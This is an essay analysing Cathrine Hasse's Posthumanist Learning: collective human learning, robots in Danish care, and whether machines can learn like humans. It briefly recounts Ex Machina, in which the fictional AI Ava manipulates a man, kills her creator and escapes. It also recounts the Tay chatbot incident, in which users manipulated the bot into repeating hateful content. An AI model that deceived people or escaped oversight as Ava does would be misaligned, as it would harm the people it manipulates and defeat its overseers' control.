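# Cathrine Hasse's "Posthumanist Learning" (2020): Robots, Cyborgs and Ultra-social Humans

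## The book and two meanings of "posthuman"

*Posthumanist Learning* (2020), by the anthropologist Cathrine Hasse of Aarhus University in Denmark, is a book about how people learn. Its subtitle is *What Robots and Cyborgs Teach Us About Being Ultra-social*. A cyborg is a human with a technology joined to their body or perception, and "ultra-social" is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for the unusual degree to which humans cooperate and learn from one another. Hasse argues that people learn as members of groups, through shared words, materials and practices, and that machine learning is different.

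Hasse studied physicists before she turned to robots. For her doctorate she did fieldwork among students in their first years at a physics institute, and she went on following the same group for more than six years, according to a profile published by UC San Diego. She later compared ideas of the right and wrong way to be a physicist at universities in Denmark, Italy, Estonia, Finland and Poland. Another project, Technucation, was about the understanding of technology that nurses and teachers need in their work. She also coordinated REELER (Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics), a study of the ethical and social problems of robots. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme gave it a multi-million grant, according to *Show me your office* in the university newspaper Omnibus.

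The book has ten chapters and sixteen vignettes, which Hasse draws from her own research and that of other academics. Several vignettes have robots in their titles ("Jibo", "Telenoid in the lab"), and one is called "Becoming physicists". While the book was under contract, its title was *Posthuman Learning*. The change to "Posthumanist" matters because "posthuman" has two meanings, and Hasse rejects one and accepts the other only in part.

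### Humanism, transhumanism and posthumanism

Humanism here means the tradition that treats the rational, self-contained individual as the standard of what a human is. It has strongly influenced schools. The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter, in *Posthumanist education?*, traces this influence to education's old aim of bringing children to majority, the point at which they can think and decide for themselves. He adds that the tradition's supposedly universal human was always specifically white, male, European and rational. Hasse means the same figure when she speaks of Vitruvian Man, Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of a perfectly proportioned male body inside a circle and a square.

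Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to surpass their biological limits. Herbrechter names the roboticist Hans Moravec, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as its advocates.

Posthumanism is a family of theories that deny that humans are separate from, or the centre of, their material and living surroundings. The literary theorist Ihab Hassan brought the word into academic use in 1977, when he suggested that five hundred years of humanism might be ending. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti (2019), in *Transversal Posthumanities*, describes the present situation as a convergence of posthumanism, which rejects the humanist ideal of Man, with "postanthropocentrism", which rejects the ranking of humans above all other species. A person could accept only one of these, for instance by rejecting Vitruvian Man as a model while still thinking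 that humans deserve special attention, which is close to Hasse's position.

### Singularists and spinozists

Transhumanists and posthumanists both speak of "the posthuman", but they mean nearly opposite things by it. Hasse distinguished the two uses in a seminar talk at the University of Edinburgh. An attendee took live notes and posted them on an EDINA blog, where the two uses are called "singularist" and "spinozist". The wording we have is therefore partly the note-taker's.

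Hasse uses "singularists" for people who expect machines or enhanced minds to overtake biological humans, including Moravec, Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's "singularity" is the moment when this happens, and Hasse has described it in two ways. In her Danish article *Innovation i kulturøkologier* ("Innovation in cultural ecologies") (Hasse, 2017), an artificial intelligence replaces people and surpasses them in ways they cannot grasp, after which human existence is over. In her handbook chapter *Humanism, Posthumanism, and New Humanism* (Hasse, 2022), people merge with machines and become so intelligent that they are no longer human. Anyone who hopes to live on in a machine would welcome only the merger, but Hasse's objection applies to both outcomes because it concerns the kind of being that results.

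The spinozist posthuman is named after the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Hasse reads Spinoza through the political theorist Jane Bennett, for whom bodies of every sort, both people and things, make room for each other, form alliances, collide or block each other's way. Thinkers on this side include Braidotti, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles and the feminist theorists Donna Haraway and Karen Barad. Haraway said in an interview with Laura Flanders & Friends, *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind*, that an individual is "embedded deeply in worlds with other people, with other organisms", and with things that are not alive. Barad holds that questions of what exists, how we know it and how we should act cannot be separated. These writers think people have always been posthuman, since nobody ever lived apart from tools, microbes and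 other people.

Hasse objects that the singularist posthuman repeats the humanists' idea of the human. In Edinburgh she cited a feminist critique, with which she agrees, that the enhanced successor is still individual, goal-directed, rational and self-improving, as well as white and male. Even with more memory, a longer life and no body, it would still be a solitary reasoner.

The robot Telenoid illustrates the point. The Japanese engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro built it small, white and rather ghostly, with stumps for arms, to find out whether everyone could love a robot that expresses "the pure human". Hasse (2020) explains in *Mennesketeknologi* ("Human technology") that Ishiguro means a human without nationality, ethnicity, gender or marks of class. If people become who they are by learning in groups, as Hasse thinks, then no pure human remains without the groups.

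The same assumption shapes the singularist idea of learning. According to Hasse, Ishiguro and Kurzweil argue that bodies do not matter and that engineers can therefore transfer intelligence to a machine. Learning would then be a capacity that a better individual could take over from another. In *Posthuman learning* (2019), Hasse replies that all learning builds on earlier learning and is collective from the start, grounded in materials and culture. Enhancing individuals would therefore improve the wrong thing. She goes on to suggest that human-like AI is not possible until robots are social in this way too.

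Hasse also draws on her group's visits to more than 20 laboratory teams in Europe, the United States and Japan. The engineers treated their robots as machines, even when films about the robots suggested otherwise. Ishiguro has a robot double of himself, which audiences take for an autonomous being. On a visit to Osaka in 2019, Hasse operated it from behind a screen, and it spoke her words in a metallic man's voice. She called it a wax-doll telephone. This is good evidence of how people stage robots, but weaker evidence of what machines can become. Hasse mentions that the laboratory was already collecting visitors' conversations in order to replace the operator with software. Most roboticists do not hold the singularist view, as Hasse says in her earlier article, so she is criticizing a widely known vision of the future rather than the profession.

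### Human learners back at the centre

Joining the spinozists is not enough to answer the singularists, as Ishiguro's case shows. Like the spinozists, he starts from the idea that people have never been separate from their technology. Without it, he says in the documentary *Robolove*, only apes would be left. But he concludes that people are already 80 to 90 percent like robots and that the distinction between the two is nonsense. Hasse sees the danger for her own discipline. If a person is a mix of human and non-human parts, including hearing aids and pacemakers, it is unclear why that person should not be called a machine.

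Education has a version of this problem. In *The Transhumanist Creep*, Bartosch argues that posthumanism and transhumanism, though distinct in theory, become hard to tell apart in everyday teaching and in the marketing of posthumanist ideas. Herbrechter (2023), in *Unlearning to Be Human*, likewise observes that people usually associate posthumanist education with enthusiasm for technology and its promises of enhancement. A theory that only insists that people and things are entangled can do little to counter this drift, because it doesn't explain what the people contribute.

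Hasse thinks humans contribute collective learning, and here she differs from other posthumanists. According to the EDINA notes, she says "Humans are not the centre of the universe", nor of the environment, but "we can re-centre human beings" and think about what we want to become. She follows the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that learning is social before it is personal. She prefers "cultureculture", a phrase from the Vygotsky scholar Luis Moll, to Haraway's "natureculture". Her own example is the night sky. Before her fieldwork with physicists, she saw stars and constellations in it. Afterwards she saw thousands of potential suns, some perhaps with planets, though neither her eyes nor the sky had changed. An account of everything physically present would miss this change, which came from learning the physicists' concepts in their company.

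She also has an ethical reason. Humans now alter the earth's crust, and Hasse asks how people who understand themselves as decentred can also see themselves as agents responsible for what they do. Her reply is that they should think of themselves as a species of learners who live by norms and could therefore learn to live by better ones. A critic might object, rightly it seems, that people can be responsible without being central to a theory of learning, just as a driver can be responsible without being central to a theory of traffic. Still, somebody has to be able to change the norms, and it is hard to say who if a theory treats a river and a town council as simply two participants among many.

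Her argument from anthropological method is more surprising. The anthropologist Tim Ingold lived with Sami herders and came to see reindeer as social beings that make their own decisions. Posthumanist anthropologists often take such work as a reason to look beyond humans. Hasse points out that Ingold attended to reindeer because the Sami did, and that he learned to do so from them. She then applies the same reasoning to robots. A researcher who lived among engineers and learned to see robots as they do would see machines. So even researchers who study non-humans learn how to see them from some human group.

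Her fieldwork in Danish care supports a related point, that people and machines do not adapt to each other equally. SILBOT was a large, clumsy, penguin-shaped robot that a Korean institute had designed to teach English. Danish municipalities bought it to give older people brain training, and one rehabilitation centre tried it with 32 participants in groups of eight. Its answers were often irrelevant, and some participants told it to shut up. It also scolded people who answered wrongly, because its speech came directly from a Korean programme. Hasse writes that people and technology must learn to adapt to one another, yet in her account the staff did nearly all the adapting. They reprogrammed the robot to give praise, moved the furniture and tested the system before each session. One employee came to work earlier and earlier to prepare and make coffee, and thought the results might not have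 come without that care.

Other posthumanists, such as Jose et al. (2025), distinguish less sharply between humans and machines. They propose an educational framework that treats humans and intelligent systems as co-agents in learning, and intelligence as a hybrid that evolves between them. Hasse also thinks machines change what people learn, and this worries her, but in her account the learners are the people. She objects as a fellow posthumanist, agreeing that no learner is separate from materials and other beings but denying that this makes all the participants alike.

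### Ava, the Vitruvian robot

Hasse applies these ideas to Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015). Nathan, a billionaire and computer genius, invites his employee Caleb to his remote estate to judge whether the robot Ava is a true AI. Caleb falls in love with her. Ava kills Nathan with another robot's help and leaves Caleb locked in. She then covers her wiring with skin, puts on a dress and a wig, and walks into a city crowd, where nobody notices her.

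By singularist standards Ava is a triumph because she outwits her maker, and Hasse calls her the new Eve of the singularity. In a short essay, *The Vitruvian robot*, Hasse (2019) allows that Ava might be a rare feminist robot, since she frees herself from a man who built her as his perfect woman. But her proportions are perfect in the way Vitruvian Man's are, and like him she is a fiction. A real Ava would not last long among humans because she is "basically a solipsist" who does not care about them. She "cannot co-create the line humans walk along", meaning that she has no part in making the shared path on which people live.

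The word "solipsist" does not quite fit Ava. Strictly, a solipsist doubts that other minds exist, and Ava can hardly doubt that, since she reads Caleb's mind well enough to use him. She also needs help from him and from the other robot. But she lacks concern for anyone else. Hasse's verdict therefore rests on the claim that a creature skilled in dealing with people will not get far without belonging to a group. The film cannot settle that, since it stops when Ava reaches the crowd. Some human swindlers do well for years, but unlike Ava, they grew up with a language and a set of customs before they began to exploit them.

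At the end of the essay, Hasse writes that actual sex robots are crude wax-doll machines, nothing like Ava, but that people who spend their lives with them may become solipsists themselves. She sees a different danger from the singularists, who discuss whether machines will come to resemble and exceed us. She fears that people, who adapt so readily, will come to resemble the isolated individual on whom engineers modelled the machines.

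### Has humanism come back?

Other posthumanists have an obvious objection to putting humans back at the centre. Herbrechter (2024), in *Dehumanisation or Humanism Without Humans*, argues that humanism always has to presuppose a human essence, which it defends but cannot define. Hasse may seem to have supplied the missing definition. In Edinburgh she called it "a human thing to be learners" and named ultra-social learning as a characteristic of being human. The social learner has replaced the rational individual, but a single trait again separates humans from everything else, and this one excludes robots.

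Hasse accepts part of the charge. In her 2022 chapter, she describes posthumanism as a stage on the way to a "new humanism" that is broader than the old one. The old humanism was about what a human is, while the new one is about ontogenesis, or how something comes into being and develops. "Human" becomes a process and a verb. She illustrates this with a study of how Danish schoolchildren imagine humanoid robots. The robots served as an "inverted mirror" because the children revealed where they drew the boundary of the human through what they would not accept as human-like.

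The answer works better against the idea of a fixed human essence than against the idea of a privileged one. Hasse thinks that the human can change, and she says in *Mennesketeknologi* that people could lose their collective way of life and drift towards the solipsism of the robots. A trait that people can lose is not an essence in Herbrechter's sense. But Hasse's ultra-social human is partly an ideal, something she wants people to go on being, and humanists have always offered an ideal of the human. Herbrechter doubts that anyone can step outside the humanist picture altogether, and if he is right, keeping some of it is not a failing particular to Hasse. Her use of a verb also has a consequence that a humanist of the older kind would not have accepted. Unlike a noun such as "human nature", which settles in advance who has it, a verb leaves open who might do it, so only the facts about how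 machines learn could exclude them.

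## Why Hasse calls humans ultra-social learners

Hasse builds her theory of collective learning on Vygotsky and on Tomasello, who compared young children with apes and concluded that humans evolved to learn from one another. She adds an account of how materials, such as chairs and scientific instruments, acquire meaning.

### Children and apes

In *The ultra-social animal* (2014), Tomasello proposes that human cooperation evolved in two steps. Early humans first came to depend on partners for food, so each had a reason to care how the partner fared. Later, as groups competed, cooperation spread to the whole group, which developed conventions, norms and institutions that every newcomer had to learn. Herrmann, Call and colleagues had already used the word "ultra-social" in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), crediting it to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who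 study cultural evolution.

Herrmann, Tomasello and their colleagues also ran a large test of the idea. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre and knew humans well. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward when its container moved. The other six were about other beings, such as following someone's gaze.

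The results mostly fit the hypothesis that humans evolved a special talent for culture, in which case the children should have led only in the social tasks. If humans were simply cleverer than other apes, the children should have done better at everything.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
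| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children's social lead depends heavily on learning from a demonstration. This skill made up a third of the social score, although it was tested in only three trials. Without it, the lead over the chimpanzees would fall from 38 percentage points to about 20. But it is also the skill that matters most to Hasse, since newcomers use it to learn what a group already knows.

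Herrmann and colleagues also consider that humans may be special at reasoning about unseen causes in general, including other people's intentions. The children beat the apes at some physical tasks with a hidden cause, such as locating an unseen reward by the noise it makes. If so, Hasse started from the wrong trait. The group replies that this ability may have evolved for understanding people and spread to objects later, which is plausible, but their data cannot show it.

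A simpler worry is that humans designed and ran the tests. The group answers that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant difference when an animal's partner was one of its own species. The children were also shyer than the apes. Later results suggest a different problem, which is that the tests probably miss a good deal about how animals differ. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did too, on a similar set of tests. But this problem hardly explains a gap as wide as the one between 86% and 10%.

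In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022), Tomasello accepts that great apes can tell what others are attending to and can collaborate flexibly. But in his view they do not seem to understand that a partner is monitoring their attention just as they monitor the partner's, or to form joint goals that oblige both partners. In *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions* (2023), he adds that apes use their partners as tools for their own benefit. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) collects contrary findings on mind reading, helping and imitation. Hasse can accept a smaller gap between humans and apes than Tomasello does, because most of her theory is about what happens to people once they are in a group.

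### First between people, then within a person

According to Nautilus, Tomasello calls his theory of cooperation the Vygotskian Intelligence Hypothesis, so Hasse is not the first to connect him with Vygotsky. Vygotsky held that each higher ability appears twice, first between people and then within the child. His best-known example is pointing. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and its mother takes the grasp as a request and hands it over. After enough of these exchanges, the baby stretches out its hand to her rather than to the toy, and the grasp has become a gesture with the meaning she first gave it.

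Vygotsky also thought that tools and signs make human thinking possible, which his followers call mediation. In *An Anthropology of Learning*, Hasse (2015) rejects a common version of this idea in which objects carry culture by themselves. She illustrates her own version with a story about a chair.

Hasse had just started a job at a teachers' union. Her boss told her that the staff were one big family and all equal, and the same message was in the staff directory. On her second day she reached the canteen before her colleagues and sat down on a simple black chair by the window. They nodded and smiled when they came in, but did not join her. Then one waved her over to the other end of the room. A secretary explained that Hasse had put her tray where the head of the organization normally ate.

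The chair looked like every other chair in the canteen, and her earlier experience had presumably taught her that an empty seat is free, so she chose the wrong one. That experience is part of her preceding learning, the concepts and experience a person already has, which shape what they can notice, ask and learn next. Her colleagues' reactions then taught her what the chair meant to them and that the staff were not all equal. A collective is a group like this, whose members share practices, materials and meanings and learn through it.

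Hasse insists that newcomers are not decoding anything. One reason to agree is that the chair keeps its meaning only as long as people keep reacting to it. If the head started eating elsewhere, the chair would become ordinary again. Over time, Hasse writes, such expectations settle in people's bodies and become the "implicit measuring stick" by which they judge their own behaviour and other people's.

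Words acquire meaning in a similar way, and Hasse calls the joint process socio-material concept formation. Hasse (2022) argues in *Language and Robots* that the meaning of "robot" isn't fixed and shifts as people's relations with robots change. A film-goer and a carer who has moved the furniture for SILBOT use the same word but have learned different things about what it refers to.

If all learning builds on earlier learning, it is not obvious how a baby could begin. Tomasello's work helps Hasse explain this. A baby may inherit a readiness to attend to people and copy them, which would let it start learning before it has any concepts.

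### From constellations to suns

Hasse's own change of perception, from seeing constellations to seeing thousands of potential suns, shows how these parts fit together. She learned to connect two concepts that she must already have had. In everyday life, the sun is the big warm thing that makes it day, and stars are small points that come out at night. Physicists treat them as the same kind of object at different distances, which suggests that other suns may have planets, as ours does. According to EDINA's notes, Hasse remarked that this was not yet widely discussed at the time.

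Hasse had also learned the constellations. They are patterns that people picked out and named, and their stars may lie at very different distances from the earth. So she was already looking at the sky with one collective's concepts before she learned another's.

Hasse learned the new ones from the physics students and physicists she met during her fieldwork. According to the notes on her talk, she did not single out a teacher, a lecture or an instrument, so the materials are the least documented part of the example. They are easier to identify in her work on particle physicists, who communicate partly through flowcharts, models and other images. *Postphenomenology* (2008) describes physicists examining pictures of detector parts, and what they perceived varied with their social and bodily experience.

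A sceptic could say that Hasse's beliefs about the sky changed but her perception did not, since she can presumably still find the Plough. In Edinburgh she cited the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who denied that there is any "bare given", meaning experience that owes nothing to concepts. But even if Sellars is right, not every new concept has to change what a person sees. A tomato probably looks the same to someone who has just learned that it is a fruit. The detector pictures are better evidence than the sky, since several people looked at the same thing and perceived it differently. Herrmann and colleagues cite another case, in which young children orient themselves in space much as great apes do, while older children follow the preferences of their own culture.

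Hasse's example of seeing stars as suns is also hard to reconcile with her view that all expertise requires bodily experience. She therefore disagrees with the sociologist Harry Collins, who holds that an outsider can master the language of physicists without taking part in their practice. Yet seeing stars as suns takes no calculation and no skill with a telescope, so it looks a lot like what Collins describes. Hasse could reply that she was physically present among physicists for years, but people also learn that stars are suns from books.

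### Devices that become part of perception

Hasse devotes a chapter of the 2020 book to cyborg technology. The main idea, that a technology can become part of how a body perceives, already appears in her earlier work, and she takes it from the philosopher Don Ihde. For example, people who are used to their glasses look through them rather than at them. Hasse adds that people have to learn what a device shows them, and that they do this within a cultural practice.

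The artist Neil Harbisson, who was born unable to see colour, is a good test of this. He wears a device that turns colours into sound. According to Nautilus, a chip at the back of his head does the computing, and a pressure pad sends the notes through his skull to his inner ear. He keeps the device on when he sleeps and showers, calls it part of his body and hears colours in his dreams. It supplied only notes, and Harbisson had to learn which colours they stood for. His preceding learning must have helped, since he has perfect pitch and had heard other people describe colours all his life.

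The part about shared practice fits him less well. The article emphasizes that he no longer has to rely on those descriptions and can create his own web of meanings. There was also no established group of people who heard colours and could have taught him to do it. Other people gave him the names of the colours and the notes of the scale, but he seems to have worked out much of the rest himself.

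### Testing the argument

Hasse does not set out her argument as a list of premises, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Humans have an unusual talent for learning from one another.
2. They form their concepts through shared activity with people and materials.
3. These concepts shape what they perceive and what they can learn next.
4. So human learning is collective from the start, even when someone later learns alone.

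The conclusion is too strong if it covers every kind of learning, as Hasse's wording does. In the abstract of *Material hermeneutics as cultural learning* (2023), reproduced on PhilPeople, she ties "all learning" to cultural practices. But small children can work some things out alone. For *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes’ tool-use behaviours*, researchers turned 12 ways that wild apes use tools into games. In one, the child had to prod balls of Play-Doh out of a tube with a stick. Children came up with the apes' techniques without being shown how.

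One reply is that sociable species may also become better at learning alone. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two species living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Borneans. But this reply is about how a species evolved, and each ape or child still solved the puzzle without help. Hasse would do better to limit her claim to concepts. A child can discover alone what a stick will do, but even the first person to suspect that the stars were suns used words and observations that came from others.

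The first premise has to allow for animals that learn from one another too. Tomasello himself, in *Human Culture in Evolutionary Perspective*, mentions whales that learn foraging techniques and chimpanzees that learn to use tools from others. Two experiments published in 2024 make it hard to reply that animals copy only what they could have discovered alone. Alice Bridges and colleagues trained some bumblebees to open a two-step puzzle box. Other bees learned to do it from them, but bees without a trained companion never managed it. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave sanctuary chimpanzees a puzzle that none of them solved in three months. After the researchers trained a few demonstrators, 14 others learned the solution.

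Human trainers supplied the original solution in both experiments, so neither shows animals improving on each other's inventions over generations. Hasse can also point to norms, since she learned where she ought to sit in the canteen, while the bees learned how to open the box. The appeal to norms is probably her best reply, but it works only if other animals have none.

It is less clear whether the word "collective" explains learning or only redescribes it. If Hasse sees suns because she joined the physicists' collective, and the evidence that she joined is that she sees suns, the explanation is circular. And if the reader in the armchair also counts as a member, it is hard to imagine any human learning that would count against the theory.

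The canteen story suggests a solution. An observer there could have recorded the colleagues' reactions separately from their effect on Hasse, and could have predicted that a newcomer who always ate alone would keep taking the head's chair. "Collective" explains something when it refers to particular people, reactions and materials, as it does here. The night sky example identifies fewer of them, so it explains less.

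Even a good explanation of this kind leaves out why humans join collectives so readily. MacLean (2016), who studies animal cognition, separates two questions: how accumulated culture has influenced human thinking, and how humans became so cultural in the first place. Hasse's theory mainly addresses the first question. For the second, she relies on Tomasello, whose group tested children one at a time and found a talent for learning from others in each child. Those children had spent two and a half years in human families, so they may have learned part of the talent. But they could hardly have learned all of it from other people, because they would have needed some of it to start learning from them.

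## Whether machines can learn as humans do

Hasse doubts that a robot could learn from people as a child does. Her argument in *Posthuman learning*, which has the subtitle *AI from novice to expert?*, runs roughly like this:

1. From birth, people learn collectively, through culture and materials, and whatever they learn builds on what they learned before.
2. Robots do not learn in this way.
3. A machine would have to learn in this way to be like a human.
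4. So human-like AI is not possible until robots are "essentially social".

"Human-like" could describe what a machine can do or how it learned to do it. If it describes how the machine learned, the third step is true by definition, and the conclusion implies little about what machines will achieve. If it describes abilities, Hasse is making a prediction, and what AI systems could do by December 2026 is strong evidence against it.

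### From novice to expert

Hasse starts from the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who in 1980 described how a person becomes skilled. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, explain the five stages. Novices follow explicit rules about features they can recognize without previous experience, as a new nurse does with a checklist of vital signs and medication times. Advanced beginners notice familiar patterns, such as the sound of an engine under too much strain. Competent performers choose a plan, which makes some details matter more than others, and begin to care how things turn out. Proficient performers see at once what matters but still deliberate about what to do. Experts mostly just act. An experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour and adjusts the care, often before the monitors register anything.

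The Dreyfuses concluded that computers would never learn like humans, because human learning soon stops relying on rules and becomes uncertain, intuitive and sensitive to context. Hasse thinks they had a point but neglected how social and cultural people are. She adds that learning builds on prior learning.

A checklist is useful to a new nurse only if she already knows what a pulse and a patient are. The Dreyfuses could answer that by "previous experience" they mean experience of nursing, which is fair, but then their first stage comes rather late in a person's learning. Even Rousse and Scapini, who defend the model, say that it follows an individual's development. They add the skills people need to coordinate with one another, such as making promises and making amends when they fail to keep them.

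Other researchers dispute the Dreyfuses' picture of the expert. The psychologist Fernand Gobet argues that experts rely on storing patterns and searching ahead through possible moves, and computers can do both. The Dreyfuses were also criticizing the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which applied rules that people had written down, whereas a language model adjusts its numerical parameters to fit examples. Hasse's objection is more durable because it does not assume that machines can only follow such rules.

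### Answers and reasons

Hasse takes a second argument from Jan Derry, an education researcher at the University of London who writes about Vygotsky. It depends on two accounts of knowing. According to representationalism, knowing something means having a representation of the world, while according to inferentialism, it means being able to give, ask for and judge reasons. Someone who has memorized the sentence "stars are suns" has a representation. They also have the concept if they can say what would count against the sentence and infer from it that other stars may have planets.

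According to EDINA's notes on her Edinburgh talk, Hasse said algorithmic learning is "based on representationalism". A robot can produce convincing representations and exchange answers, but it cannot reason from them. It also lacks "determinate negation", roughly a grasp of what a claim rules out.

An audience member with a background in psychology objected that people are more automatic than they think and come up with their reasons afterwards. Hasse replied that people learn to think in a "normative space that is already there", where not everything is acceptable. This is a good answer because other people can reject a reason even if the speaker made it up afterwards. But it implies that reasoning is partly a matter of how a speaker responds to challenges, so describing a machine's internal workings is not enough to show that it can't reason.

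Yet Hasse often argues from what is inside the machines. In *Mennesketeknologi*, Hasse writes that robots of every shape contain the same ones and zeros and the same stepwise instructions. *ChatGPT med Relationel Sokratisk Uvidenhed* ("ChatGPT with Relational Socratic Ignorance"; Hasse, Bruun and Knaap, 2025) calls it anthropomorphism to say that language models "train" or "learn", and describes the technology as opening, closing and strengthening connections between numbers at high speed. That description is accurate enough, but describing the experienced nurse as a mass of firing neurons would also leave out her expertise.

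People do not always think about reasons either. Hasse mentioned a school class that Derry had followed, in which pupils read the Ten Commandments and then wrote ten of their own on a topic they chose. Hasse called this engaging but very narrow reasoning. Presumably a pupil could write commandments in the right form without asking why anyone should live by them.

Another listener asked whether we should build machines that think inferentially, if we could. Hasse thought this was "virtually impossible", partly because AI systems were still so limited, but she added, "I may be wrong though". She also wondered whether such machines ought to have rights.

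### What Tay took from Twitter

Microsoft's chatbot Tay seems at first to have learned socially. Hasse's last chapter, "Sociality by Proxy", includes a vignette titled "Learning like Tay". *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes the case in detail. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the personality of an American woman aged 18 to 24. The company had trained it partly on the repartee of improvisational comedians and expected it to become more lifelike by learning from users. Within hours, users had goaded it into praising Hitler and calling the moon landings a hoax. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, reactivated it a week later and soon had to withdraw it again.

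Tay made some of its offensive statements by repetition rather than learning, after people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan told one another how to use a feature that made it repeat them. But Neff and Nagy also write that Tay's learning algorithms very quickly reproduced the worst racism and sexism on Twitter. This looks uncomfortably like Hasse's story about the canteen, in which a newcomer did something, people reacted, and the newcomer changed. It also mattered who Tay interacted with. Microsoft had built it on the technology of XiaoIce, a chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly on Chinese social media, where it by all accounts behaved better.

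Hasse and Tay differed in how well they could understand people's reactions. When a colleague waved Hasse over to the other end of the canteen, she knew enough about people to work out that she had made a mistake. A teenager who repeats a neo-Nazi slogan to amuse a message board usually knows it is a provocation. Tay showed no sign of telling a prank from a sincere opinion. After it insulted the game designer Zoe Quinn, she posted a screenshot and criticized "content neutral algorithms". A human newcomer might have learned from such a protest, but in Tay's case Microsoft had to intervene.

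Tay therefore took its behaviour from a group without becoming a member of it, which fits Hasse's second premise. Tay is weak evidence about machines in general, though, because developers now train language models on far more text than Tay had before releasing them, and then use people's ratings to discourage abusive output.

### What machines can do in 2026

AI systems have refuted the claim that machines cannot reason from their representations by proving major open conjectures. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns computing tasks that are hard to solve even approximately. A proof is a chain of reasons, and this one has a formal version written for a proof-checking program.

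It is also hard to argue that such systems only rearrange old answers. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Hasse could point out that a proof checker only tests whether each step of a proof follows logically. Mathematicians decide whether the theorem is worth proving, and they learn from one another which problems matter. But this does not make a machine's reasoning any less valid.

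Bodies turn out to matter less for ability than Hasse's theory would suggest. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. A system that had learned largely without a body could therefore use one more often than not, although this body was simulated and could not get hurt. The test did not measure whether the model would learn from having a body as a child does.

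### How the machines came to do it

Hasse's claim about how machines learn is harder to test. Developers train language models on the written record of human groups. People then judge the models' answers, and their judgements make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. Models also work in teams, dividing up tasks and checking one another's results. If the second premise means that machines learn apart from human culture, it is false. Hasse and colleagues themselves mention that people help select which connections training strengthens.

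A better version of the premise concerns change over time. In *Language and Robots*, Hasse contrasts fixed representations with human concepts, which change with people's practices. Her team asked Danish schoolchildren to draw robots. Most drew lifelike companions that could talk, dance and watch films, but children who had built robots, or had a brother who did, drew something much more like a machine. A language model can respond to new information within a conversation, and software can store notes for the next one, but the model's parameters usually change only when its developers train it again. It is debatable how fundamental this difference is, since people also rely on notes.

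A second difference is who can change the norms. Hasse's group once asked roboticists at a conference in Prague what they meant by hoping the next generation of robots would be "better", and the roboticists could not answer. Developers who train a model have to decide what counts as better, at least well enough to reward it. Children also start with other people's standards, but they grow up to dispute them and occasionally change them for everyone. A language model can write a good argument against its own guidelines, but its developers decide whether to revise them.

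Whether machines can learn as humans do depends largely on what being "essentially social" requires. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that people and AI systems may already be producing a shared stream of data on the internet from which machines could develop a cumulative culture. Machines may meet Hasse's condition fairly soon if contributing to such a culture is enough. But a team of efficient agents would not meet it, however much they invented, if being social also requires the concern for others that Hasse found missing in Ava.

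### Machines as cultural technologies

Another explanation for these abilities is that they come from the human groups behind the data. *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. It argues that we should not think of the models mainly as intelligent agents.

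This partly fits Hasse's view, because it makes people the learners and treats knowledge as collective. It also explains why machines could learn so much without joining a group, since the groups had already written a great deal down. But Hasse holds that words get their meaning from shared practice with materials, which makes it puzzling that a machine could learn so much from text alone. A language model is an extreme case of Collins's outsider, who masters the physicists' language without doing physics. Either texts preserve more of a practice than Hasse allows, or the models can use words well without having their meaning, a view that becomes less plausible as their ability grows.

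The theorems are also a problem for Farrell and his co-authors, because a cultural technology such as a library doesn't prove theorems. They could reply that a technology can produce something new without being an agent, as when a market produces prices that no trader worked out. The comparison is weaker for a model that pursues a task over many steps and corrects its own mistakes. A system could also be both a cultural technology and an agent.

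Their view does help with the question of whose culture a model passes on, which the model's abilities don't settle. In Aarhus University's *Meet a SHAPE researcher*, Hasse says that the Danish idea of *dannelse*, or cultivation, disappears from ChatGPT's answers about education unless the user asks for it. She attributes this to the model's roots in mainly American traditions. Dodik and Weigel (2026) go further in *Synthetic Sociality*, arguing that generative models automate "social doing", the work people do to build connections with one another, as well as intellectual work. The models could do this only because companies had already turned social life into data. Dodik and Weigel also distinguish between models that replace a relationship and those that mediate one.

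### People who adapt to machines

Long before ChatGPT, Hasse saw Paro, a robot seal that calms people with dementia, stand in for human company. Its promoters in Danish care said it would make care more efficient and free staff from hard, demeaning tasks. Hasse objected that the seal took over human contact that many carers enjoyed. She met an old woman with dementia who talked to Paro for a whole night.

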